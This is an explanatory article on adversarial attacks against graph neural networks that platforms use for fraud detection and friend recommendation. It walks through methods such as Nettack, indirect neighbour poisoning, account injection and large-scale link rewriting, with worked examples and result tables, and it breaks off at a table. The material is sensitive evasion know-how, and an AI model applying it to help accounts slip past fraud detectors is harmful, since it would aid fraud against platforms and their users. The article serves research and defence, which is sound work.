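# Security risks of machine learning on social and citation graphs

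## How models that learn from connections judge an account

In mathematics, a graph is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Accounts joined by friendships form a graph, and so do scientific papers joined by citations. Many online services now run machine learning on such graphs, for instance to detect fraudulent accounts or suggest friends. Their models compute the answer for one node partly from the data of the nodes around it. This usually makes the answer more accurate, but it also means that somebody who controls the surrounding accounts can change the answer for an account they don't control.

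### Four graphs, and what services compute on them

The most familiar graph records friendships. When Anna accepts Boris's request on a social network, an edge joins their nodes. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes such a graph at the Russian network VK, with 194 million users and 28 billion edges. Follows are similar but have a direction, and on most platforms Anna can follow Boris without asking him.

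Shops and content platforms keep a graph of users and items. When Anna buys a kettle, for example, an edge joins her node to the kettle's. Pinterest, where people save images to themed collections, uses a variant without user nodes. *OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds this graph from Pins (an image with some text) and boards (the collections). An edge joins a Pin to every board that contains it, and other edges join one Pin to another when people looking at the first go on to save or click the second. These edges are by-products of behaviour, so every account that can save or click helps create them.

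In a payment graph, the edges join people to the cards, devices and sellers involved in their transactions. If Anna and Boris pay with the same card, they are two links apart even if they have never met. *BRIGHT* (Zhang, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes work at eBay on fraud detection with such a graph, which aimed to catch risk that spreads over several links. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are references, each running from the newer paper to the older one. Academic work on attacks relies heavily on citation graphs because they are small and public.

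Companies often mix several types of node in one graph. The job-matching graph in LinkedIn's *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) contains members, jobs, recruiters and courses. Some edges record events, such as an application or a candidate's message that a recruiter accepted, and others record attributes, such as a skill that a member and a job share.

Services use these graphs for three tasks. Node classification uses a few nodes with known labels to predict the labels of the rest, such as whether an account is fraudulent or what topic a paper covers. Link prediction estimates which edge will appear next, as in friend suggestions. Ranking orders candidates. Link prediction and ranking overlap in practice. For example, VK's model scores a user's pairing with each person on a list of possible friends, and learns from whether people acted on the suggestions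 they were shown.

### One round of message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers computed from the node's own data and that of the nodes around it. The list starts as the node's features, which for an account might be its age, its posting rate or the words in its profile. In one round of message passing, the model computes a weighted sum of each node's list and its neighbours' lists, multiplies the sum by a matrix of trained parameters and applies a simple non-linear function. The result replaces the node's old list, and a second round repeats the procedure on the new lists.

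*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of the field, highlights two properties of this design. The order of a node's neighbours makes no difference, and the model applies the same parameters to every node, so once trained it can process a graph of any size. It can therefore apply the same computation to an account registered this morning as to a ten-year-old one, and can pass the new account's data to its neighbours in the same way.

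Most of the early research on attacks uses one particular GNN, the graph convolutional network. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, write one round of it as

H(l+1) = σ( D^(-1/2) (A + I) D^(-1/2) H(l) W(l) )

The symbols stand for the following:

- H(l) is a table with one row per node, holding the representations after l rounds. H(0) is the table of original features.
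- A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.
- I is the identity matrix. Adding it to A links every node to itself, so that a node's own data stays in the sum.
- D is a diagonal matrix with the degree (the number of links) of each node in A + I. A node with three neighbours has a 4 there, because the link to itself counts.
- W(l) holds the parameters that training adjusts.
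- σ is the non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The two factors of D^(-1/2) give the edge between nodes i and j the weight 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are their degrees in D. If both nodes have three neighbours, the weight is 1/4. If one has 99 neighbours and the other has three, it is 1/20. Each contact therefore has more influence on a sparsely connected account than on a popular one.

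A small example shows how data travels between accounts. Tara and Umar are friends, Umar and Vic are friends, and Tara and Vic have no link. Each account has one feature, which is 1 if other users have reported it for spam and 0 if not. Only Vic has been reported. The example leaves out the trained parameters. Counting each account's link to itself, the degrees are 2 for Tara, 3 for Umar and 2 for Vic, so each friendship has a weight of 1/√6, or about 0.41. After one round, Vic's value is 0.5, Umar's is 0.41 and Tara's is still 0, because her sum includes only herself and Umar, who both started at 0. In the next round, Umar's new value enters Tara's sum with a weight of 0.41, and her value becomes 1/6, or about 0.17, all of which comes from Vic. If the reports against Vic disappear, Tara's value returns to 0, although her record and list of friends have not changed.

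A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose data can affect the output for that node. With one round, the field covers the node's direct neighbours. A second round extends it to everything within two links, and each further round extends it by one more link. The classifier that Zügner and colleagues attack has two rounds, followed by a step that turns each node's numbers into class probabilities.

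On the social network VK, some users have tens of thousands of friends, and Utushkin and colleagues report that a single user can have tens of millions of others within two links. Processing that many for every user is impractical, so the VK model draws at most 30 neighbours at random for each node at each step, which caps a computation at 30 direct neighbours and 900 beyond them. Pinterest's system instead runs random walks from a node and keeps up to 150 of the nodes they visit most. The receptive field in deployed systems is therefore a sample, and a node two links away may or may not be in it on a given day.

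### Why neighbours improve accuracy

Most graph models rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Friends often share a town or a school, papers tend to cite papers on their own topic, and accounts that share a stolen card are probably involved in the same activity. Where homophily holds, a node's neighbours are extra evidence about the node. Suppose each friend of an account has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the same class as the account. A guess based on one friend is then right 80 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among five is right 94 per cent of the time. This assumes the five friends are independent, but real friends are not, so the true gain is smaller, and it disappears if one person chose all five to swing the vote.

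Badrinath and colleagues at Pinterest trained their model with and without the graph, which gives one of the cleaner measurements of how much the graph adds in practice. They tested how often the model ranked the right item in the top ten when it was mixed with a large set of random ones. In matching related items, the success rate was 0.440 with no graph, 0.529 with the edges between Pins and boards, and 0.609 once they added the edges between Pins. In predicting what a user would engage with next, the graph raised the rate from 0.375 to 0.580.

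The evidence from VK is less direct. A version of the model that received only each user's age, gender and number of friends scored 0.524 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the full model scored 0.628. The gap indicates that a sparse profile contains little useful information, so the model has to rely heavily on the pattern of connections. It does not measure the value of the graph itself, because both versions used message passing.

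Gains are not always this large. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on credit records from Tencent's Weixin Pay, learning from a graph gave only a modest advantage over models without one. Bahi considers where message passing is worth the computation it requires to be an open question, and lists weak homophily as one of the conditions under which it fails in many fields. The choice of edges also matters a good deal. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Snapchat graph that began with all friendships between recently active users and was then cut to edges between people who had been in contact recently. The new graph was far sparser, and Snapchat's measures of friend recommendation rose by between 5.8 and 10.8 per cent.

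Even in methods that predate graph neural networks (GNNs), a new edge can alter the result for people who had no part in creating it. Google's PageRank scores a web page by how often a reader who follows links at random would arrive at it, so a link from a high-scoring page raises the score of the page it points to, and part of that increase passes to the pages linked from there. Before Snapchat adopted GNNs, its recommender found candidates largely by following the graph to friends of friends. VK still uses Adamic–Adar, a 2003 formula that counts the friends two people have in common and gives less weight to those who have many friends. GNNs also pass the contents of neighbours' profiles along the edges, so those contents can affect the result too.

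### Graph models in use

Several companies have published descriptions of the graph models they run. LinkedIn's *LinkSAGE* (2024), for example, describes an earlier version of its job-matching graph. The sizes below are the companies' own figures.

| Operator | Graph | Size | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Pins and boards | 5.6 billion nodes, 63.5 billion edges | Choosing and ranking content for feeds | Badrinath and colleagues |
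| Snapchat | Users | About 900 million nodes, 16.8 billion edges | Friend recommendation | Zhao and colleagues |
| VK | Mutual friendships | 194 million nodes, 28 billion edges | Ranking friend suggestions | Utushkin and colleagues |
| LinkedIn | Members, jobs and their attributes | Billions of nodes and edges | Job matching | *LinkSAGE* |

The teams that built these systems reported the benefits themselves, usually from tests on live traffic. VK tested its model against the previous one for two weeks and saw 16 per cent more friend additions from recommendations. Pinterest credits its model with about 2.5 per cent more saves across the site, summed over five applications. These are large effects for mature products, which is why companies accept the expense.

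Fraud detection is harder to survey because operators have good reason to keep quiet about it. The eBay team designed its model for real-time use in production, but *GraphFAS* (2026) gives stronger evidence of actual use. It describes a tool that searches transaction networks for useful warning signs. The tool had by then been in production for over two years and handled millions of accounts a day. WeChat Pay already had a graph-based fraud model in operation when *Grad* (2025) tested a replacement there.

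One graph can also feed decisions that seem largely unrelated. Snapchat reused the representations from its friend recommender as inputs to other models, including one that detects bad actors, for which Zhao and colleagues report improvements of more than 25 per cent on internal measures. Someone who forms links to appear in friend suggestions may therefore also affect whether the abuse detector flags them. However, the GNN rarely determines the outcome alone. At VK, its score is one input to a further ranking model, so changing the score does not necessarily change the ranking.

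### What this changes for an attacker

A conventional spam filter scores each account from that account's own record, such as its age and how many messages it sends per hour. Once training is over, the filter is fixed, so changing other accounts' records doesn't affect the score. Zügner and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to change a trained model's result for a record must change that record itself if the model is of this type.

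A GNN computes a node's score from the whole graph, or at least from everything in the node's receptive field, so changes to other nodes can affect it. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, the node whose classification the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. In their example of an indirect attack, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to alter the prediction for another account that he does not control. They did not assume such attacks would succeed. Classifying nodes jointly might make predictions more stable, because honest neighbours could outweigh one false record, or it might let a single manipulation affect many nodes, and only experiments could show which effect was stronger.

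The experiments use the terms "evasion" and "poisoning" from the wider study of attacks on machine learning. In evasion, an attacker changes the data that a trained model receives. For example, a spammer befriends ten ordinary users, and the unchanged model now scores him as ordinary. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data used to train or retrain the model. A ring of false accounts might behave well for months so that the next version of the model learns to associate the ring's pattern of links with honesty.

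Evasion and poisoning are hard to separate on graphs. Researchers commonly train a classifier on the entire graph, including the unlabelled nodes it will have to classify, so manipulating those nodes also alters the training. Zügner and colleagues therefore retrain the model after each attack and count only the effects that remain. At a company like VK, which periodically recomputes its users' representations and also retrains the model from scratch, a false friendship would similarly act as evasion at the next recomputation and as poisoning at the next retraining.

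Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. An engineer who left the company with a copy of the model, for example, could calculate which new link would change a score the most. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to observe which of his accounts the platform suspends. Black-box attackers usually train a surrogate model, a stand-in they use to plan changes against the real one. An outsider might train a GNN on public friend lists and use it to work out which links to add. This can succeed because attacks often transfer between models. Zügner and colleagues found that changes computed against one model also misled others, even when the attacker knew only part of the graph. Pinterest, Snapchat and VK have all published code for their systems, which would help an attacker design a surrogate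 but would not supply the trained parameters or the private graph.

The budget is the number of changes an attacker may make. Zügner and colleagues count each altered feature and each added or removed edge as one change and cap the total at Δ. With Δ = 5, an attacker could add three links and change two words in a profile. They also require every altered edge to touch an attacker node and the overall distribution of degrees to still look natural, so that the manipulation is hard to detect. This budget is easy to compute with but is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Following a stranger takes one click, whereas linking two established accounts requires the attacker to own, buy or hijack at least one of them, yet each counts as one change.

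## Reaching a target through accounts it never deals with

An attacker who controls only other people's accounts usually has less effect on a target than someone who can edit the target itself. How much less depends on where the attacker's accounts are in the graph and how many other connections dilute their influence.

### Direct and indirect attacks

Zügner and colleagues write v0 for the target and 𝒜 for the set of attacker nodes. Within the budget Δ, the attacker may change only the features of nodes in 𝒜 and links with at least one end in 𝒜.

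The attacker wants some wrong class c to score as far as possible above the original class c_old of the target v0. It therefore tries to maximise ln Z(v0, c) − ln Z(v0, c_old), where Z is the probability the model assigns after retraining on the altered graph.

In a direct attack, the target v0 is the only node in the attacker set 𝒜, so the attacker edits the target's own profile or links. In an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, v0 is outside 𝒜. Read strictly, the rule on links still lets an attacker node add or drop its own link to the target. Because that changes the target's links, it makes more sense to count it as direct and to reserve "indirect" for attacks that leave the target's data and links unchanged.

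Indirect attackers can be at different distances from their target. If somebody hijacks the account of Tara's friend Umar, the attacker is one link from Tara, who accepted Umar as a friend. A stranger who befriends Umar is two links away. Tara has never dealt with the stranger, may not be able to see the friendship, and can cut her connection to the stranger only by dropping Umar.

On a social network, Umar at least has to accept the stranger. In a payment graph, the intermediate node may be a shop or a smart contract (a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency), and anyone who uses it becomes linked to it. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) uses such shared intermediaries to reach accounts the attacker doesn't control, although its method also requires the attacker to have corrupted the model's training.

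### A worked example

Suppose a service uses a detector much simpler than any real one. Legitimate accounts start with a value of 1 and attacker accounts with −1. In each of two rounds, every account's value becomes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The service flags any account that ends below 0.5. The target, T, has one friend, B. The attacker runs k accounts, each linked only to B.

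In the first round, T stays at 1, because T and B both started there. B averages itself, T and the k attackers, and falls to (2 − k)/(2 + k). In the second round, T averages its own 1 with B's new value:

score of T = ½ × [1 + (2 − k)/(2 + k)] = 2/(2 + k)

Two attackers bring T to exactly 0.5, which still passes. Three bring it to 0.4, and the service flags T.

Attackers closer to T need fewer accounts. If T accepts one attacker as a friend, T's score drops to 4/9, or about 0.44. If the attacker hijacks B, so that B starts at −1, T's score drops to 0.

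Now give T some other honest friends, each linked only to T. Their values stay at 1 and pull T's average back up.

| T's other honest friends | T's score with three attackers at B | Limit as attackers at B increase | Attackers needed at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.60 | No number is enough |

B contributes only one value to T's average, so even a completely corrupted B can't outweigh T and three honest friends. The attacker can get around this by working through more than one friend. If T has four friends and four attackers each link to the same two of them, those two friends fall to −1/3 in the first round and T ends at 0.47. The service then flags T, which no number of attackers linked to B alone could achieve.

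B's other honest friends also protect T. If B is T's only friend and has m other honest friends, T's score is (2 + m)/(2 + m + k), and the attacker needs more than m + 2 accounts. If B has 100 other honest friends, the attacker needs at least 103 accounts.

An attacker has more options against a trained model than in this example. The model uses many features and weights some of them heavily, so the attacker can look for the ones that shift its prediction most towards the wrong answer.

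### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues designed, searches for those features and for the most damaging links. It first trains a surrogate model on the original graph. The surrogate is a two-round graph convolutional network with the non-linear function removed, which leaves a single product, Â²XW. Here Â is the matrix of link weights D^(-1/2)(A + I)D^(-1/2), X is the table of node features, and W merges the parameters of both rounds.

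The target's row in Â² gives the weight of every other node in the target's result. For a node u that shares contacts with the target but has no link to it, the algebra in the Nettack paper gives

weight of u = 1/√(d_v0 × d_u) × (sum of 1/d_b over every shared contact b)

where each d is a node's degree, counting its link to itself. The weight falls as the target, the attacker or the contact between them gains links, and it rises with each contact they share. The same pattern appears in the worked example, although the exact weights differ.

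Nettack then scores every permitted change by how far it would move the target towards the strongest wrong class. For a feature change, the score is the altered node's weight multiplied by the difference between what the feature contributes to the wrong class and to the original one. Adding or removing a link changes Â² itself, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates only the affected entries, which makes it practical to test thousands of possible links.

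Nettack makes the change with the highest score, rescores everything on the altered graph, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. This greedy approach is fast but can miss a pair of changes that only work together.

Nettack uses two checks to keep its changes inconspicuous. The first fits a power law to the graph's degree distribution before and after the changes, and rejects any link that makes the two fits differ by more than a small threshold. The threshold is strict enough to reject 95 per cent of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution.

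The second check limits changes to features, which in the citation graph Cora-ML are the words in a paper's abstract. Nettack may delete any word, but may add one only if it often appears with words the paper already contains. Without this rule, the attack altered words such as "david" in papers on neural networks and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, changes that a reader would probably notice.

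### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation graphs, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and on Polblogs, a graph of links between American political blogs. They averaged results over five random splits of the data, with 40 targets in each. The surrogate had classified every target correctly before the attack. The budget was the target's degree plus two. For indirect attacks, they picked five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood.

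The last four columns of the table show the share of targets that a retrained graph convolutional network still classified correctly. As a baseline, the researchers also linked the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes.

| Graph | Nodes | Average degree | No attack | Direct | Random links to the target | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 5.7 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
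| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3.6 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 27.4 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Direct attacks succeeded almost every time. Indirect attacks worked on roughly a quarter of the targets in the citation graphs, and did slightly less damage than attaching random links to the target itself. Even this was under favourable conditions, since an average paper in Cora-ML has five or six links and five attackers from its neighbourhood could be nearly all the papers it was linked to.

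On Polblogs, five attackers are less than a fifth of an average blog's neighbours, and the indirect attack barely worked. Dilution is the obvious explanation, but the graph's degree clearly isn't the only thing that matters, because the altered data affected other models very differently. When Zügner and colleagues trained the Column Network, another graph model, on that data, its share of correct answers fell from 0.92 to 0.62. The share for DeepWalk, an older method that learns from random walks and ignores features, rose from 0.63 to 0.91, so the attack apparently helped it.

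The researchers also tested Nettack when they gave it only the part of the Cora-ML graph closest to the target. Direct attacks still did significant damage when given 10 per cent of the nodes. Indirect attacks needed about 75 per cent, and more changes. An indirect attack has less influence on the target, so it probably depends more on an accurate surrogate.

These are 2018 results on very small graphs. Three quarters of Cora-ML is about 2,100 papers, while three quarters of VK's friendship graph would be some 145 million accounts. The experiment can't show whether an attacker needs to know a fixed share of a graph or just a large enough region around the target, so it leaves open whether real attackers could know enough.

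### From two links away

Nettack's indirect attackers were close to the target. In *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Takahashi (2020) asked whether a single node further away could mislead the model. The paper's attack, PoisonProbe, changes only one node's features and leaves all links intact. It uses the model's gradients (how the output responds to small changes in each feature) to find the smallest change that moves the target into a chosen wrong class.

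Takahashi ran 200 trials in each setting, with the target, the wrong class and the altered node all drawn at random.

| Rounds of message passing | Distance from the target | Success on Cora-ML | Success on CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 link | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 links | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 links | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 3 links | 54% | 87% |
| 4 | 4 links | 17% | 64% |

For comparison, Nettack's indirect attack with one neighbouring attacker succeeded in 68 per cent of trials on Cora-ML and 55 per cent on CiteSeer. In the Cora-ML column, success against a two-round model drops from 92 per cent at two links to zero at three, which is outside the model's receptive field. The 8 per cent success at three links on CiteSeer must have some other cause, since a two-round model doesn't read anything that far away, and Takahashi doesn't explain it.

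The high success rates depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. PoisonProbe has full access to the model and no fixed limit on how much it can change, and the paper describes no retraining after the attack. PoisonProbe can also give a word any value between 0 and 1, whereas a real abstract either contains the word or doesn't. When Takahashi counted only changes of size 1 or less, about the size of adding or deleting one word, success from two links away on Cora-ML fell to around 40 per cent.

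Choosing the altered node carefully brought that figure back up to about 65 per cent. Takahashi ranked nodes by "poisoning efficiency". For a node two links from the target, this is the sum of 1/(number of neighbours) over all the contacts the two share, which is essentially the sum in Nettack's formula. For 85 per cent of targets on Cora-ML, the top-ranked node needed the smallest alteration. On average, that alteration was roughly a tenth of the size needed at the bottom-ranked node.

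An altered node also affects the other nodes around it. On Cora-ML, an attack from two links away changed the classification of 22 other papers on average, compared with 11 for an attack from a direct neighbour. Every two-link attack changed the result for at least one other paper. Takahashi added a penalty for such side effects, but it reduced the average only from 22.2 to 22.1. An operator could therefore notice a distant attack from the cluster of odd results around it, even if the target looked normal.

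PoisonProbe suits networks whose links an attacker can't alter. Takahashi gives the example of sensor networks, which Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) studied in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*. They assume that the operator has secured the target sensor and that the attacker can falsify the readings of only a few others. Their attack uses a GNN explanation tool to find the sensors that contribute most to the target's anomaly score. If there are more of these than the attacker can falsify, it keeps the most central ones. It then computes small false readings for the chosen sensors.

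Across three real datasets, the detectors' F1-score, which combines the share of anomalies a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell by between 36 and 50 per cent on average. Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target is entirely ineffective if its surroundings are unsecured. Their results don't fully support this, because a detector whose score has halved still catches some anomalies. The result may also apply less well to social networks, where an attacker usually has to change a whole word or link rather than shift a reading by a small fraction.

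### Choosing accounts without access to the model

An outsider who can't see the model at all can work out which accounts matter, because much of an account's influence depends on the graph alone. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, connect this to the older problem of choosing which few people in a social network should receive a message first so that it spreads as widely as possible. In one common version, each person adopts the message once the combined influence of contacts who have already adopted it passes a personal threshold.

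Ma and colleagues show that misclassification follows a similar rule, under a simplifying assumption about the network's non-linear function. They measure the influence of account i on account j by imagining a walker who starts at j and, at each step, moves to a random neighbour or stays put, all with equal probability. The influence is the probability that the walker is at i after a set number of steps. The model misclassifies j when

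total influence of the altered accounts on j > θ_j

The threshold θ_j is the lead of j's correct class over its strongest rival, divided by how strongly the altered features favour that rival.

The worked example fits this rule. With three attackers, a walker from T reaches B with probability 1/2 and then a particular attacker with probability 1/5, so each attacker has an influence of 0.1 and together they have 0.3. Changing an attacker's value from 1 to −1 lowers T's score by twice that attacker's influence, so the three together lower it from 1 to 0.4. T's threshold is 0.25, because that much influence lowers the score to 0.5. If T had three more honest friends, the attackers' total influence would be only 0.12, which is below the threshold, so T would be safe.

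An attacker without access to the model doesn't know the thresholds, and finding the best set of accounts is computationally hard even when they are known. Ma and colleagues therefore treat each threshold as random. If high positive thresholds are no more common than low ones, each extra account adds less to the expected damage as the set grows, and choosing accounts greedily gives a result provably close to the best. They tested this assumption by training a network on the Cora citation graph 1,000 times, and it was roughly true for most of the papers they examined.

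They then altered 1 per cent of the papers in Cora, chosen from outside the best-connected tenth, and left the trained model unchanged. The accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 85.5 to 68.8 per cent. Choosing the papers at random lowered it only to 77.6 per cent. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell further, from 87.7 to 55.9 per cent. The altered papers would account for only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from papers the attacker hadn't touched.

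This is strong evidence that influence can spread through a graph, but weaker evidence that an attacker can reach one particular person. The attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible, regardless of which papers were affected. The attacker also shifted selected features by 10 units, although the original values never exceed 1. Choosing those features required no queries to the model, but it did require training 20 models on the same dataset with labelled examples.

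*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Visa Research, comes closer to a directed attack. It uses a surrogate to choose the accounts and their false features together, and it can push the surrounding accounts towards or away from a chosen class. Yang and colleagues point out that an account's false features should all favour the same wrong class, or they may cancel out. They also restrict the attacker to accounts with few links, reasoning that celebrities' accounts are hard to take over.

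That restriction weakens attacks meant to cause general damage. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) prove that for a simplified network the most disruptive feature change splits into two independent parts. The graph determines how much to alter each node, in proportion to the square root of its degree, and the trained parameters determine which features to alter. Well-connected nodes get the largest changes because they affect many others.

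In Nettack's formula, a node's weight in the target's result falls as the node gains links, if the contacts it shares with the target stay the same. For an attacker with a single target, an account with few links that shares a contact with the target can therefore be more useful than a popular one. Mafi and colleagues offer a version for attackers who control only some nodes, but they don't claim it is optimal.

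### How other connections dilute an attack

Most measurements of how a target's number of links affects its vulnerability come from direct attacks. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the fewest link changes that would make a graph convolutional network misclassify each paper in Cora and CiteSeer. Papers with more links generally needed more changes, though many needed fewer than half as many changes as they had neighbours. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which connects fake accounts to its targets, also succeeded less often against well-connected ones, probably because one new neighbour among many has little effect.

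*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) re-evaluated existing attacks under common conditions and found that the average misclassification rate on Cora was nearly 0.9 for papers with one link and negligible for those with 14 or 15. Attacks also appeared 9.8 per cent weaker on average when the evaluation took the number of links into account in choosing targets, rather than choosing them at random. Some published success rates may therefore be considerably higher because the targets had few links.

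Zügner and colleagues found a much smaller effect of degree. After direct attacks, 0.3% of targets with up to five links were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with more than 100. However, they allowed the attacker more changes for targets with more links, up to 102 for a blog with 100 links. A popular account is hard to attack with a few links, but it isn't safe from an attacker who can change hundreds.

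When an attacker has a budget of that size, the model may be right to change its answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studied artificial graphs in which the best possible classification is known. When the links carried enough information, changing about as many links as the target had was enough, on average, to change the correct answer. An account whose friends have all been replaced may really belong in a different class. This objection is weaker for indirect attacks, which leave the target's own links alone.

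The same work also found real papers that were surprisingly hard to misclassify. On Cora-ML, the median paper with a single link withstood more than ten link changes. The work used a comparatively weak attack, and attack strength greatly affects such estimates, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the rate of nearly 0.9 in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. Nodes with few links are easier to attack on average, but not all of them are fragile, since the model may still be very confident about some.

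In an indirect attack, the attackers' influence is diluted twice, because the model averages their data with that of the middle contact's other neighbours and then averages the result with that of the target's other friends. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025), which describes an attack with newly added accounts, considers only direct neighbours for this reason. Strong indirect influence therefore requires a target with few connections, and either a contact with few honest links or several contacts that the attackers can surround together. A new account whose only friend is also new fits this description well, but an established user with dozens of active friends doesn't unless the attackers can get close to many of those friends at once.

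In the worked example, where T's only friend is B, the attackers have to make up more than half of the group containing B and its neighbours. Sampling friends at random, as VK does, doesn't remove this requirement, because the attackers' share of the sample matches, on average, their share of B's friends.

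## What an attacker can change: links, accounts and text

How close an attacker can get to a target's friends depends on what he can change, and researchers have made very different assumptions about this. In some experiments he can change any link in the graph, while in others he can only register new accounts or edit the text on his own accounts. The table lists these powers from the hardest to obtain to the easiest.

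| Power | Who has it on a social network | Who has it on a payment network |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting links between other people's accounts | An employee or intruder who can write to the database | An employee or intruder who can alter stored transactions |
| Using hijacked accounts | Someone with stolen or bought passwords | Someone with stolen cards or logins |
| Adding new accounts with their own links | Anyone who can get through registration | Anyone who can pass the identity checks, or open a shop or a cryptocurrency wallet |
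| Changing only what accounts say | Any user | Any customer or shop, in the fields they fill in themselves |

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* why few attackers can rewrite other people's links. On a site like Facebook, an attacker would have to break into the members' accounts or the database, or persuade the members to add and delete friends. An insider with write access could change the links, but might find it easier to change the target's status directly.

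A hijacker can create links from a stolen account and benefit from its age and existing friends, but can't change a link between two accounts they don't control. On a payment network, they also can't undo past transactions, and each new link requires a purchase or transfer that the account's owner may dispute. New accounts have no history to exploit, and people may reject their friend requests, though shops rarely refuse their purchases.

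Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that attacks on account data are the realistic case, because users control most of their own data but can rarely change the graph. In their example, a user in St Petersburg who wants a model to place him in St Louis can change the language and timing of his comments and fake his location tag. The argument holds for links between strangers but is too strong for a user's own links, since anybody can follow new accounts. It also fits payments less well, because although a shop can rewrite its description, a customer can change the amount or time of a payment only by making a different payment.

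### Rewriting links in a large graph

Attacks that rewrite links used to work only on small graphs. The usual method stored a value for every possible pair of nodes, so its memory use grew with the square of the number of nodes. For PubMed, a citation graph of about 20,000 papers, such an attack needs around 20 gigabytes of memory. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million shop items, the table of pairs alone would need 24 terabytes, although the existing links fit into 2.5 gigabytes.

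Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid the full table by looking at a small random part of it at a time. Their attack treats a change to a link as a probability. This matters because a link that either exists or doesn't has no gradient, whereas the model's error responds smoothly to three tenths of a link. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random block of node pairs and give each pair a probability of being flipped, starting at zero. A flip adds a link where there is none and removes one where there is.
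2. Run the model with these partial links, calculate how its error responds to each probability, and adjust the probabilities to increase the error.
3. Reduce the probabilities until the expected number of flips is within the budget.
4. Keep the most promising pairs, replace at least half of the block with new random pairs, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the probabilities that remain. Then flip each pair at random with its own probability, and use a draw that stays within the budget.

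For example, suppose the budget is two flips and the probabilities of the four pairs in a block have risen to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 2.4, which is over the budget, so the attack subtracts 0.1 from each and gets 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. It keeps the first two pairs and draws two new ones. The memory it needs depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible pairs.

Geisler and colleagues also changed what the attack tries to maximise. The standard measure of error keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack with a small budget wasted many of its changes on nodes the model already misclassified. They replaced this measure with ones that favour nodes close to the boundary between two classes, which doubled the loss of accuracy in one comparison on PubMed.

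The sampling did not weaken the attack on Cora-ML. When allowed to alter 10 per cent of the links, the attack lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional network from 0.827 to 0.645, compared with 0.662 for a method that used the full table. On Products, altering about 2 per cent of the links pushed accuracy below 60 per cent, roughly what a model that ignores links achieves. Judging by the storage figures, Products has about 62 million links, so the attacker would have to alter some 1.2 million of them.

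Researchers ran a version of the attack for single targets on a citation graph of 111 million papers. It was a direct attack, meaning that it changed only the target's own links. Limited to one change for every four of those links, or five changes for a paper with 20, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against an undefended model. The size of a graph therefore does little to protect an individual node.

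Geisler and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole graph, the model and the correct labels, and can alter anyone's links. Hardly anyone outside the company running the network would have that much knowledge and access. The results are most useful to an operator who wants to know how badly a model could fail.

### Adding accounts

Sun and colleagues designed NIPA to attack a graph without changing the links between existing nodes. It adds false nodes to the data before training. At each step, a program picks a false node, links it to another node, and chooses the false node's label. The program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward of 1 if the step lowers the accuracy of a simulated classifier and −1 if it doesn't. The false nodes have about as many links on average as genuine ones.

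The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network after training on the altered data. In the last column, the attacker placed the links and chose the labels at random.

| Graph | No attack | 1% more nodes | 10% more nodes | 10% more, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.773 | 0.701 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
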